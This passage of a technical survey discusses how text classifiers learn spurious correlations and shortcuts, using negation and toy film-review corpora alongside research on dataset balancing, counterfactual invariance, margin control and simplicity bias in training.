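| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
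| 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the top row, "pizza" predicts a positive label even though replacing it with "sushi" would never change that label, so a word can be informative without affecting the label. In the next row, "isn't" does not help predict the label, but changing it to "is" would reverse the label of every sentence that contains it.

"Isn't" is uninformative whenever β₊ = β₋, and "delicious" is uninformative whenever β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both conditions hold only if both betas are one half, so all the words are uninformative only in the bottom row, where α is also 0. People would have to write "isn't disappointing" as often as "is delicious", and they don't. Eisenstein adds that a bigger grammar would have more such conditions, so natural datasets that meet all of them would be extremely rare.

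This weakens the idea that a correlated word is a sign that something is wrong with the data. Gardner and colleagues count even the ordinary frequency of "amazing" in positive reviews as a kind of human bias. In Eisenstein's grammar, "delicious" can predict a positive label just because people use plain wording more often than negation, which is hard to call bias.

Unequal betas aren't always a sign of confounding, either, although Eisenstein describes them that way.

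The invented corpus of 1,000 film sentences fits his grammar with β₊ at about 0.90 and β₋ at about 0.63. But the corpus has no confounding, and "not" predicts a negative label there only because there are more "good" sentences for it to reverse.

For Eisenstein, the important question is which correlations would hold in other data. α could easily change sign if the reviewers preferred sushi, but it is much harder to imagine reviewers using "delicious" as a complaint. Word meanings mostly stay the same from one kind of text to another, but frequencies tend to vary, and the betas are frequencies too. A model that had learned "isn't" as a sign of a negative review, without learning what it does to an adjective, would do worse if the betas changed.

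We can't tell from the percentages alone which correlations are safe. "Pizza" in the top row and "delicious" in the fourth are both listed at 75%, but only "pizza" is a spurious feature in the causal sense. To tell them apart, we have to know that the choice of food doesn't determine the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without such domain knowledge.

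That knowledge can come from a language model. Ravuru and Srivastava start from a definition much like that of Gardner and colleagues, which counts any feature that shifts the probability of a label as spurious. But they ask a language model to propose only patterns that aren't logically necessary for the task, and they test each pattern by editing it out while preserving the correct label. In two sets of film reviews, the patterns that passed their statistical filter were sentiment words. Removing these barely changed the classifier's answers, so they counted none of the 13 they could test as shortcuts. Because the edits kept the sentiment the same, this shows only that the classifier didn't depend on those particular words, not that it ignored sentiment words altogether.

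Eisenstein ends with a problem for both approaches. Both "delicious" and "isn't" can be informative or uninformative, and changing either one changes the label. Yet many people feel that sentiment belongs to "delicious" and that "isn't" only modifies it, so a correlation between "isn't" and the label seems worse than one between "delicious" and the label. He suggests that looking at many tasks at once might give a reason to treat the words differently, if we prefer each word to bear directly on only a few labels.

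### Balanced words, unbalanced pairs

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, take the argument of Gardner and colleagues and extend it. If a word is suspect because its context can change its meaning, a pair of words is suspect for the same reason. They give a training set of four sentences:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
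| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could fit the four sentences by learning that "not" reverses the meaning, but it could also memorise the four pairs. It would then probably label "not very good" as positive, because it contains "very good", and would have to guess the label for "good" on its own.

Schwartz and Stanovsky use the XOR function to show the problem with the obvious remedy, which is to balance pairs as well. XOR's label is 1 when exactly one of two symbols is 1. The left half of the table is already balanced for single symbols. To balance the pairs, they add the right half, which repeats each pair after a star with the opposite label.

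| Original input | Label | Added input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | \* 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | \* 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | \* 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | \* 1 1 | 1 |

Every pair now occurs with both labels, and they conclude that no model could learn the function from this data. That is slightly too strong, because the star reverses the label, as "not" does, and a model that takes account of the star can still fit all eight rows. But one could then balance combinations of three, and so on up to the length of the longest text. Every complete text would then be as likely to have one label as the other, so there would be nothing left to learn. They leave open whether there is a "sweet spot" in between, with no spurious correlations but enough signal.

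Balancing single words can also make word pairs less balanced. When Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) reweighted SNLI in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* to balance 3,866 single words across labels, the average imbalance in a sample of word pairs rose from 0.059 to 0.122.

I don't think this refutes the idea of a competency problem, which requires only that single features be uninformative. The answer is expected to depend on combinations of features.

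 It does mean that a dataset can meet the definition and still reward a model that has memorised phrases.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that complete balancing would be undesirable even if it were possible, because it would stop a model from learning the default assumptions readers use to fill in what writers leave unsaid. For example, people assume that a question about who the president of the United States is refers to the real world at the present time, although the answer would be different for 2019 or for the television series *The West Wing*. They also assume that someone who has received a gift is happy, unless they learn otherwise. Schwartz and Stanovsky call these defaults fallback meanings and consider the ability to use them central to understanding language.

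If the only word you can see in a sentence from the film corpus is "good", the best guess is that the sentence is positive, and that guess is right 80% of the time. A model trained on a balanced version of the corpus would have no reason to guess positive over negative.

They recognise that defaults can mislead. In one example, a writer commented that, to their great surprise, a film had turned out different than expected. A RoBERTa model trained on film reviews labelled the comment positive with 99.99% confidence, although the writer could just as well have been disappointed. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather have a model abstain or ask for more information in such cases. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between gender and profession, where they think developers should discourage models from having a default. And they accept that balancing can remove some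 spurious correlations and help models generalise.

### Changing the text and keeping the answer

Instead of counting words, one can change something irrelevant in a text and see whether the model's answer changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, made this precise. (Eisenstein was one of the colleagues, and his reply draws on the idea.) Let Z be something that shouldn't influence the prediction, such as a film's genre, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

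f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

For example, a model that predicts star ratings should predict the same rating if "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, becomes "Hugh Grant", a romance actor. The definition doesn't specify Z, so here too someone has to supply domain knowledge.

Veitch and colleagues describe two ways Z can become associated with the label without affecting it. One is confounding. If people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book buyers also mark more reviews as helpful, positive reviews will seem more helpful. The other is selection. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the score within the dataset.

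Either association may differ in other data. Veitch and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the invariant model that does best on the training data is also the best invariant model for new data in which only these associations have changed.

However, the best invariant model may not be the best model. An enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A model that predicts helpfulness and is invariant to sentiment has to ignore any detail that comes from enthusiasm, even though detail is useful everywhere. Veitch and colleagues call an association "purely spurious" if there is no such loss. In that case, once one knows Z and the part of the text that Z doesn't affect, the rest of the text doesn't help predict the label.

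They need this assumption to prove that an invariant model is the best protection against the worst possible change in the associations. They also need it for the weaker result about the best invariant model when the text determines the label, as with votes for helpfulness, but not when the label comes before the text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a rating.

Joshi and colleagues describe purely spurious features as those, like a film title, that have no effect on the label. "Not" does affect the label, so it is surprising that Veitch and colleagues used negation words as their Z in a MultiNLI experiment. That seems to require a model to ignore "not".

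The apparent conflict comes from considering two different changes. Veitch and colleagues treat a negation word as a sign that the writer intended to use negation. The workers who wrote MultiNLI received the label first. If a worker who had to contradict a premise about a boy in a pool had decided against negation, they might have written "The pool is empty" instead of "Nobody is in the pool". Both are contradictions, so a perfect reader would give them the same label. Deleting "not" from a finished sentence is a different change, and it should often change the label.

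Nobody can observe what a worker would otherwise have written, so Veitch and colleagues train models with a penalty computed from ordinary data. A marginal penalty pushes the model to give each answer equally often with and without negation. A conditional penalty requires this only among examples with the same correct label. On theoretical grounds, they recommend the conditional penalty when the label comes first. In their experiment, the marginal penalty did not help, but the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation and reduced overall accuracy only slightly.

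The three rules for the film corpus show how much the choice matters:

| Rule | Score | Same answer after deleting "not" | Meets the marginal condition | Meets the conditional condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore "not" | 80% | always | yes | no |
| "Not" is always negative | 94% | in 60 of 200 sentences | no | no |
| Combine the words | 100% | never | no | yes |

The marginal condition favours the rule that ignores "not", while the conditional one favours the correct rule. Any model that is always right meets the conditional one, whichever words it uses, because its answers can't vary among examples with the same label. This may be why the conditional penalty worked for a necessary feature.

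It also means that meeting such a condition is weak evidence of invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that no set of independence conditions limits how often a model's answers would change. As with Pearl's coin, the same counts can come from answers that never change and from answers that always do. They also proved that when all the variables are discrete, invariant models almost always must ignore everything that Z affects. If Z affects everything, only a model that gives the same answer to every input is invariant. A reader who treats "good" and "not bad" alike would be a rare exception, and such exceptions depend on exact relationships between the variables.

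Another approach is to look for correlations that differ between sources of data. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested invariant risk minimisation, a training method that penalises a model if the best way of using its features differs from one source to another. They created associations in three ways, including confounding and selection, and reversed them in the test data. On that data, the method beat ordinary training in all nine comparisons, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but it did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data like the training data. It needed more careful tuning when the shortcut was an actor's name that carried some meaning. So it seems well suited to removing links like the one between pizza and praise, but less obviously suited to a word like "not".

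### A fair test and a useful model

Some of this disagreement is about the word "spurious". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers. The criteria for judging a correlation included whether it holds in new data (44% of papers), whether it is relevant to the task (36%), whether it does harm (28%) and whether a human would use it (18%). Some papers used more than one of these, and only 4% used a causal definition.

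Much of the remaining disagreement disappears if we separate what a test should measure from what a deployed model should use. Suppose someone tests the three rules on equal numbers of "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" sentences. The rule that ignores "not" falls from 80% to 50%, and the rule that always treats "not" as negative falls from 94% to 75%. The correct rule still gets 100%. The balanced test is much better at showing which rule handles negation correctly, as Gardner and colleagues would expect. But a company whose customers write sentences in the original proportions would want to know that always treating "not" as negative is right 94% of the time.

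Schwartz and Stanovsky need not object to such a test, because they argue against balancing the training data and recommend building large test sets instead of large training sets. Eisenstein considers the statistical and causal views complementary. He argues that a word that predicts the label may be a spurious feature, and that researchers need domain knowledge to decide whether it is one.

Researchers disagree about whether to train models on balanced data. Gardner and colleagues write that balanced data is needed to evaluate systems and "presumably" to train them, while Schwartz and Stanovsky think that training on it would deprive models of useful defaults. Researchers also disagree about whether all correlations with single words have the same status. Eisenstein denies it, as do Joshi and colleagues. Serrano and colleagues, two of whom helped write *Competency Problems*, apply that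 paper's claim only to NLI and to detecting duplicate questions, where they consider it relatively uncontroversial.

The claim is most convincing if "spurious" means that a word shouldn't settle the label by itself. Joshi and colleagues agree that "not" shouldn't. The claim would be wrong if "spurious" meant that a word shouldn't affect the answer, because the correct rule depends on "not" even in the balanced film test, where no single word predicts the label.

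## How does confounding make a model lean too hard on a necessary feature?

A model can be right to use a word and still rely on it too much. Joshi and colleagues explain this with a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. In the diagram, a common cause, C, stands for whatever produced the text, such as a reviewer with an opinion and certain writing habits. Arrows lead from C to every word, and from the words to the label.

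A word can be associated with the label because it affects the label, as "not" does, or because a third variable, C, affects both, which is confounding. For example, if a search engine mostly returns favourable reviews of famous films, the title "Titanic" will predict a positive label without affecting it. The word "not" can be associated with the label in both ways at once.

In NLI, the word affects the label, but workers also used it as a quick way to write contradictions and had much less reason to use it in entailments. It therefore appears in contradictions more often than its own effect would explain.

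### The same words, paired differently

The invented corpus of 1,000 film sentences has no confounding, because "not" appears in 20% of the sentences with "good" and 20% of those with "bad". Polite reviewers, however, would often write "not good" about a film they dislike and hardly ever write "not bad". We can imitate them by moving "not" from 50 of the "not bad" sentences to 50 of the "good" ones.

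| Sentence contains | Correct label | Original corpus | Confounded corpus | "Not" is always negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | positive | 560 | 510 | right |
| "not good" | negative | 140 | 190 | right |
| "bad" | negative | 240 | 290 | right |
| "not bad" | positive | 60 | 10 | wrong |
| Score of the crude rule | | 94% | 99% | |

The corpus still contains "good" 700 times, "bad" 300 times and "not" 200 times. But 190 of the 200 sentences with "not" are now negative, so

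P(negative | not) = 190 / 200 = 0.95

The effect of the word itself has not changed, because it depends only on how many sentences have each adjective:

P(negative | do(not)) = 700 / 1,000 = 0.70

The difference of 0.25 comes from confounding. In the original corpus, both figures were 0.70. PN and PS are still 1, because editing a sentence has the same effect as before. But "not" now appears in 27% of the sentences with "good" and only 3% of those with "bad", so its presence is strong evidence that the adjective is "good".

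The crude rule labels every sentence with "not" as negative, so this raises its accuracy on the negated sentences from 70% to 95%. That accuracy will fall to 50% if the next group of reviewers writes "not bad" as often as "not good", and such frequencies tend to vary between sources, as Eisenstein pointed out. The overall score would still be 90%, because 800 of the 1,000 sentences don't contain "not".

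A similar estimate for real NLI data is much rougher. Suppose that the three labels are equally common, that negation is rare, and that it always applies to the whole hypothesis. Negating every hypothesis would then turn only the entailments into contradictions, so about a third of the pairs would be contradictions. In the SNLI count by Poliak and colleagues, 84% of the hypotheses with "no" were contradictions. Real negations often apply to only part of a sentence, but the gap is so large that the workers' habits probably explain much of it.

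### Ten sentences against 990

A model that combines the words makes no mistakes on the confounded corpus, but training may not lead to that rule, partly because there is little to gain from it. Developers usually train classifiers to minimise the log-loss, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label.

Suppose a model already handles the 800 sentences without "not" perfectly but treats all 200 with "not" alike. It minimizes its loss by giving each of those 200 a 70% chance of being negative in the original corpus and a 95% chance in the confounded one. Its average loss over all 1,000 sentences is then 0.122 in the original corpus and 0.040 in the confounded one. Learning what "not" does to "bad" can therefore lower the loss by only about a third as much in the confounded corpus.

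The exceptions are also greatly outnumbered. At the start of training, when the model gives every sentence an even chance, each example has about the same influence on the adjustments, and 990 of the examples fit the crude rule. Later, the model becomes confident about those 990, and the other ten account for nearly all the remaining loss. But the model can get those ten right without learning anything about negation, by memorising unrelated words in them, such as "lighthouse" in one and "Tuesday" in another.

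### A perfect feature that goes unused

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied this kind of failure in a task simple enough to analyse. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The input is a list of 300 numbers:

x = (10z, y, δ₁, …, δ₂₉₈)

Each example has 300 numbers. The first is a shortcut, z, multiplied by 10 so that the model learns from it faster. In 90% of the training examples z equals the label, y, and in the rest it equals −y. The second number, called the stable feature, is y itself, so a model that used only that number would always be right. The other 298 numbers are random noise. The model is linear, so it adds up the weighted numbers.

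The model was trained on 1,000 examples and tested on 1,000 others in which z equalled y only 10% of the time. It classified every training example correctly, but its test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data. The final loss was only about a billionth, so training had not got stuck.

The model was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut gave the right answer, but on only about 30% of those where the shortcut was wrong, which Puli and colleagues call leftover examples. A model that depended more on the stable feature than on the shortcut would have scored at least 50% on both groups. This model had learned the hundred or so leftover training examples from their noise, which did not help it with new ones.

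### Why training prefers the shortcut

The explanation depends on margins. An example's margin is y × f(x), the correct label multiplied by the model's output. It is positive when the model is right and grows with the model's confidence. In these terms the log-loss is

loss = log(1 + exp(−y f(x)))

which keeps falling as the margin grows. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. Puli and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that, if a linear model can classify all the training examples correctly, gradient descent on this loss tends toward one particular solution. Of all the sets of weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, it is the one with the smallest sum of squares, up to an overall scale. This is called the max-margin solution.

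The shortcut adds less to that measure than the stable feature does. To add 1 to a margin, the stable feature needs a weight of 1, whose square is 1, whereas the shortcut needs a weight of 0.1, whose square is 0.01. A model that relies on the shortcut alone gets the leftover examples wrong, but it can use the noise to correct them.

Suppose there is only one leftover example, and the noise weights are proportional to that example's noise. Raising the constant of proportionality by 1 raises that example's margin by about 298 but changes a typical other example's margin by only about 17 (the square root of 298), because the noise in different examples is unrelated. By a rough calculation for 1,000 examples, relying on the shortcut and the noise together requires a total squared weight of about 0.04, compared with 1 for the stable feature alone.

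Puli and colleagues proved that this can also happen with many leftover examples. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number of leftover ones, d the length of the input, and B the factor that enlarges the shortcut. There are constants N₀, C₁ and C₂ such that, if

n > N₀, 0 < k < n/10, d ≥ C₁ k log(3n), and B > C₂ √(d/k)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(3n), the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. In words, the exceptions must be few, there must be enough noise to memorise them, and the shortcut must be large enough. The model then gets at most half of new leftover examples right. The conditions allow more examples than weights, so the problem isn't limited to huge models that could memorise anything.

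The paper's experiment may not meet the theorem's conditions. It had about 100 leftover examples, right at the limit of n/10. That makes k log(3n) about 800, so 300 dimensions are enough only if C₁ is below about 0.37. The theorem shows that a preference for large margins can cause this failure, but it doesn't quite prove that this preference caused the failure in the experiment.

### Equal margins as a remedy

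A model that used only the stable feature would have the same margin on every example. Puli and colleagues proved that the converse holds in their task when there are more examples than weights, so a model with equal margins on every example must be using only the stable feature. Equal margins give one equation per example, and with random noise and more equations than unknown weights, only one solution is possible.

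They therefore tried "margin control", a family of losses that fall until the margin reaches a threshold and then rise again. One of them adds a penalty for large outputs to the log-loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(−y f(x))) + λ f(x)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Other researchers had already proposed this version, called spectral decoupling, for different reasons.) When Puli and colleagues gave the 300-number task to a neural network, ordinary training did worse than chance on the test, while margin control reached 100%.

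They also tested four versions on three common benchmarks. In CelebA, the model predicts whether a celebrity is blond, and the shortcut is gender. In Waterbirds, it tells waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background. In CivilComments, it detects toxic comments, and the shortcut is the mention of certain demographic groups.

The table gives each model's accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut it handled worst. Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast are rival methods that use one trained model to find the likely exceptions and then train a second model to handle them better. Developers choose a method's settings using separate validation examples, and the second column shows whether those examples were marked with the shortcut as well as the label.

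| Benchmark | Shortcut marked? | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Correct-n-Contrast | Margin control (four versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | yes | 72.8% | 75.2% | 81.1% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CelebA | no | 57.5% | 53.3% | 67.8% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | yes | 70.8% | 71.7% | 68.0% | 75.9–80.5% |
| Waterbirds | no | 69.1% | 71.7% | 60.0% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CivilComments | yes | 60.1% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.8–69.9% |
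| CivilComments | no | 60.7% | 53.4% | 61.4% | 65.6–67.8% |

Every version of margin control beat ordinary training on every benchmark. Its advantage over the rival methods was most consistent when the shortcut was unlabeled, which is more realistic if nobody knows what the shortcut is. It was also faster than they were and took no longer than ordinary training. But each figure is an average of only two training runs.

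Ordinary training could also do much better with different settings. On CelebA, its accuracy in the worst group varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the weight decay (which keeps shrinking the weights). Puli and colleagues suspect that large values of both imitate margin control by keeping the margins from growing. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found that large learning rates reduced reliance on shortcuts across a wide range of datasets and networks. To explain this, they emphasise the confident mistakes that models make on the exceptions when the learning rate is high.

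Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the preference for large margins is not the only cause. They analysed linear networks trained on squared error, which already penalises outputs for being too large. Their examples form clusters, and if the clusters' centres lie at right angles to one another, the direction of each cluster gets a weight of size

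w = πm / (V + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and V = 0.1, for instance, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.82, and one with 5% gets 0.33. If V were zero, both would get a weight of 1.

Lim and colleagues also proved that, as the spectral decoupling penalty becomes very strong, log-loss produces the same relative weights as squared error, so the larger cluster still dominates. This is consistent with the theorem on equal margins because that theorem assumes a noise-free stable feature. Real features are rarely noise-free, so margin control probably reduces the problem without removing it.

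### From an irrelevant feature to "not"

The shortcut in the 300-number task is an irrelevant feature, so its PN and ideal weight are both zero. The same is true of the background in Waterbirds. CivilComments is arguably less clear, since naming a different group can turn a harmless comment into an insult. The word "not" has a high PN, so a model that gave it no weight would be wrong.

For the film corpus, we should therefore compare z to the crude rule, not to the word. The rule agrees with the correct label in 99% of the confounded sentences, and the ten "not bad" sentences are the leftover examples. The stable feature corresponds to the combination of "not" and the adjective, which determines the label. The argument about exceptions then seems to carry over, because the crude rule fits nearly all the sentences, the ten exceptions are far less than a tenth of the data, and incidental words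 can serve as the noise. A model could score 100% in training and still get most new "not bad" sentences wrong.

The proof doesn't apply here because Puli and colleagues put the stable feature into the input as a ready-made number. Here, a model has to build the composite from two words, which can be hard even without confounding. The crude rule and the composite also share the word "not", so they aren't separate inputs with separate weights.

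Margin control suits a necessary feature better than requiring the answer to stay the same when "not" is removed. Equal margins allow the model to use "not", as long as it is equally confident about "not good" and "not bad". Of the three rules for the film corpus, only the one that combines the words gives equal margins. However, a large network might also achieve them by memorising the ten exceptions. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that when a model has more weights than examples, more than one solution can have equal margins.

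### Predictivity and availability

Multiplying z by 10 was a simple way to make the shortcut easy to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use "availability" for how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. They distinguish this from the feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data.

The researchers generated data with a core feature that indicated the correct label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was no more predictive. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied it by a larger factor before mixing the two features into a list of 100 numbers. They then compared each trained network to the statistically best classifier, so that sensible reliance on the shortcut would not count as bias.

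When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Networks with more layers were more biased.

Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger a × μ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. For example, μ is 1.28 for a feature with 90% predictivity and 1.04 for one with 85%. By this formula, the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as available as the other.

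The theory predicts no such bias in linear networks, but the model that failed in the 300-number task was linear. The two results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues' inputs contain no extra noise, so a linear model has nothing it can use to memorise the exceptions.

They found the same pattern in Waterbirds pictures. As the background became more predictive in training, the networks' accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell much more than an ideal classifier's would. Accuracy on these birds improved when they made the background less available, for example by enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour.

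Confounding raises the predictivity of "not" from 70% to 95% among the negated film sentences, without changing its availability. Its availability is probably already high, because "not" is short, common and always spelled the same way, while the composite requires the model to combine it with another word. If so, a fairly small amount of confounding might be enough to make a model rely on the crude rule. This is an extrapolation, since Hermann and colleagues studied only artificial data and images.

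### How much confounding, and for how long?

The amount of confounding that does harm varies greatly between experiments. Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, trained models to predict an event's sound from artificial video data, in which an irrelevant aspect of its appearance was tied to the event with a chosen probability. They then tested the models on data without that tie. The error was 0.0013 when the probability in training was 50%, 0.0021 at 90% and 0.0026 at 95%, but 0.1816 at 100%. A few exceptions to the tie were enough for the models to learn the true cause. In the 300-number task, however, exceptions made up 10% of the data and the model still failed, probably because it could memorise them.

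Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measured how long a network takes to learn the core feature. They gave it new examples throughout training, so memorising old ones did not help. The learning time hardly changed as the correlation between the shortcut and the label grew, then rose steeply once the correlation passed a threshold. Even at a correlation setting of 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. When the supply of examples was limited, slower learning meant worse final performance.

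In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a task closer to negation. The label depends on two symbols together, neither of which predicts it alone, just as "not" and the adjective work together. A third, irrelevant symbol agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the training examples.

They proved that if λ is small enough relative to the length of the input, the network ends up getting nearly all the ordinary examples right and nearly all the exceptions wrong. This happens even when there are enough examples for the network to learn the combination if the third symbol were absent. The network learns the third symbol first and soon has large margins on the ordinary examples. Those examples then cause hardly any further adjustment, so the network almost stops learning the combination.

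In simulations with a larger λ, the network could still learn the combination later in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also includes a proof that, in a different simplified model, a network learns the shortcut faster early in training.

LaBonte and Muthukumar give a formula for the later stage in an idealised network with a single neuron. The network's grasp of the combination grows at the rate

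R = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

In the film corpus, the crude rule has 6% exceptions before confounding and 1% after. If we treat the crude rule as the third symbol, R falls from 0.31 to 0.09, and a combination starting from a strength of 0.01 would take about 3.6 times as long to overtake the shortcut. The comparison is loose because "not" is part of the combination, unlike the third symbol.

In these simulations, the network still encoded the third symbol after it had learned the combination, with separate neurons for the symbol and the combination. Qiu and colleagues saw the same separation. A model needs some information about "not" to read "not bad", so keeping it isn't a fault, but neurons that still treat "not" as negative by itself could interfere.

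*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports related evidence from the language model Tülu 3, which tends to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers to two-part maths problems. The researchers varied the numbers of such answers with and without the phrase in the training data, and the model's use of the phrase changed with the mix. When they left the phrase out of the data entirely, the model never used it.

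Extra training seems to help mainly when it brings new exceptions. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues and by LaBonte and Muthukumar, the networks that eventually learned the core feature received new examples at every step. Puli and colleagues' linear model was trained on the same 1,000 examples 50,000 times and did not recover. For the film corpus, a hundred new "not bad" sentences would probably help more than many extra passes over the same ten.

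## Why can a model fail even when nothing is confounded?

The second cause that Joshi and colleagues name, an unlearned interaction, can make a model fail even when nothing in the data is confounded. Suppose the film corpus has 250 sentences of each kind: "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad". "Not" now appears equally often with both adjectives, and each of the three words appears in as many positive sentences as negative ones, so no single word can serve as a shortcut to the label. A model can still fail because it may never learn how the words combine.

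### What adding up words can't do

Some models can't learn this combination. One example is a classifier that only adds up evidence from single words. Let b be its score before it counts any words, and let g, d and n be the weights of "good", "bad" and "not". The classifier labels a text "positive" when its total score is above zero.

| Sentence contains | Score | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | b + g | positive |
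| "not good" | b + n + g | negative |
| "bad" | b + d | negative |
| "not bad" | b + n + d | positive |

Adding the scores in pairs gives

score("good") + score("not bad") = 2b + g + d + n = score("bad") + score("not good")

To get all four kinds right, the classifier would need the left sum to be above zero and the right sum below zero. But the two sums are equal, so it gets at most three kinds right.

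An additive model can get three of the four kinds of sentence right. If b is 0 and the weights are 1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and −2 for "not", only "not bad" comes out wrong. These weights amount to the crude rule that any sentence with "not" is negative. The proof doesn't depend on how many sentences there are of each kind, so an additive model does best when it gets only the smallest group wrong. Its accuracy is then 94% on the original corpus, 99% on the confounded one and 75% on this one.

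Logistic regression, the standard way to train such a classifier, doesn't reach 75% on the balanced corpus. It minimises the average log-loss, which is a convex function of the margins. The equation above means that the four margins always add up to zero, so the average loss is lowest when they are all zero. If the weights start at zero, training leaves them there, and the model assigns each label a probability of 0.5 for every sentence, with an average loss of 0.69. The weights in the last paragraph have an average loss of 1.00, because the confident mistake on "not bad" adds more loss than the three correct answers remove.

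A neural network can solve the problem with one extra neuron that outputs 1 when "not" and "bad" are both present and 0 otherwise. With a weight of 4, this neuron raises the score of "not bad" from −3 to 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged, so all four margins are 1.

Longer combinations pose the same difficulty. In "It isn't true that the film is not good", the label depends on two negations and an adjective, which can combine in eight ways. A model with a weight for every word and every pair of words can get at most seven of them right, because its eight margins also add up to zero. A large network can represent such combinations, but it has to find the right ones among a huge number of possibilities.

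### Short patterns first

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) examined what language models had learned partway through training by testing them on artificial text that contained only simple patterns. It used Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. In one kind of text, each token (a word or part of a word) had its usual frequency but did not depend on its neighbours. In another, each token depended only on the one before it. The models' error on both kinds reached a first low point within about 64 to 256 training steps, and always earlier for the text with independent tokens.

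Later studies, which Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Position*, found that models' predictions first match the frequencies of single tokens, then pairs, then triples, across different model sizes and designs.

Longer combinations are too numerous to count directly. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, therefore made "clones" of a text collection, which keep interactions only among a limited number of tokens. To make a clone, they trained a simplified transformer to fill in hidden words. (Transformers are the type of network behind BERT and nearly all current language models.) In an ordinary transformer, how much one position influences another depends on the words there. In the simplified version, this influence is fixed for each pair of positions, and the only other operation between layers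 is squaring. Squaring multiplies signals from different tokens together, so each additional layer roughly doubles the number of tokens that can interact. With n layers, the limit is

2^(n−1) + 1

which is 3 tokens for two layers, 9 for four and 33 for six. These numbers include the hidden token.

Rende and colleagues trained the simplified networks on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. Starting from 620 stories, they repeatedly hid one token, used a network to propose a replacement, and accepted or rejected it by a standard sampling rule. The two-layer network produced sentences in which neighbouring words often fit together but the whole doesn't, such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

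Finally, they trained an ordinary four-layer transformer on the real stories and tested it on the clones as it learned. For about the first 6,000 steps, its error was almost the same on all of them. After that, the results diverged:

| Clone keeps interactions among | Error stops improving much after |
|---|---|
| up to 3 tokens | about 10,000 steps |
| up to 9 tokens | about 30,000 steps |
| up to 33 tokens | still improving when training ended |

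A small GPT-style model, which predicts the next token instead of a hidden one, showed the same order. On artificial data with interactions among four tokens, the simplified network's error plateaued twice, first at the error of the best two-token model and then at that of the best three-token model.

By this count, predicting a label from "not" and an adjective involves three items, the two words and the label. A network should therefore learn this interaction relatively early, and the one in "It isn't true that the film is not good" later. But these experiments tested filling in words, not classifying sentences, and they showed a delay rather than a permanent failure. They also don't show roughly how many examples each kind of interaction needs. Rende and colleagues caution that their sampling may have left some unintended correlations in the clones.

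Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns, which happen to be simple. For negation, it may be hard to tell whether simplicity or frequency explains the preference, because "not good" is both short and common, while the constructions that break the usual rule tend to be longer and rarer.

### Parities, staircases and a dial

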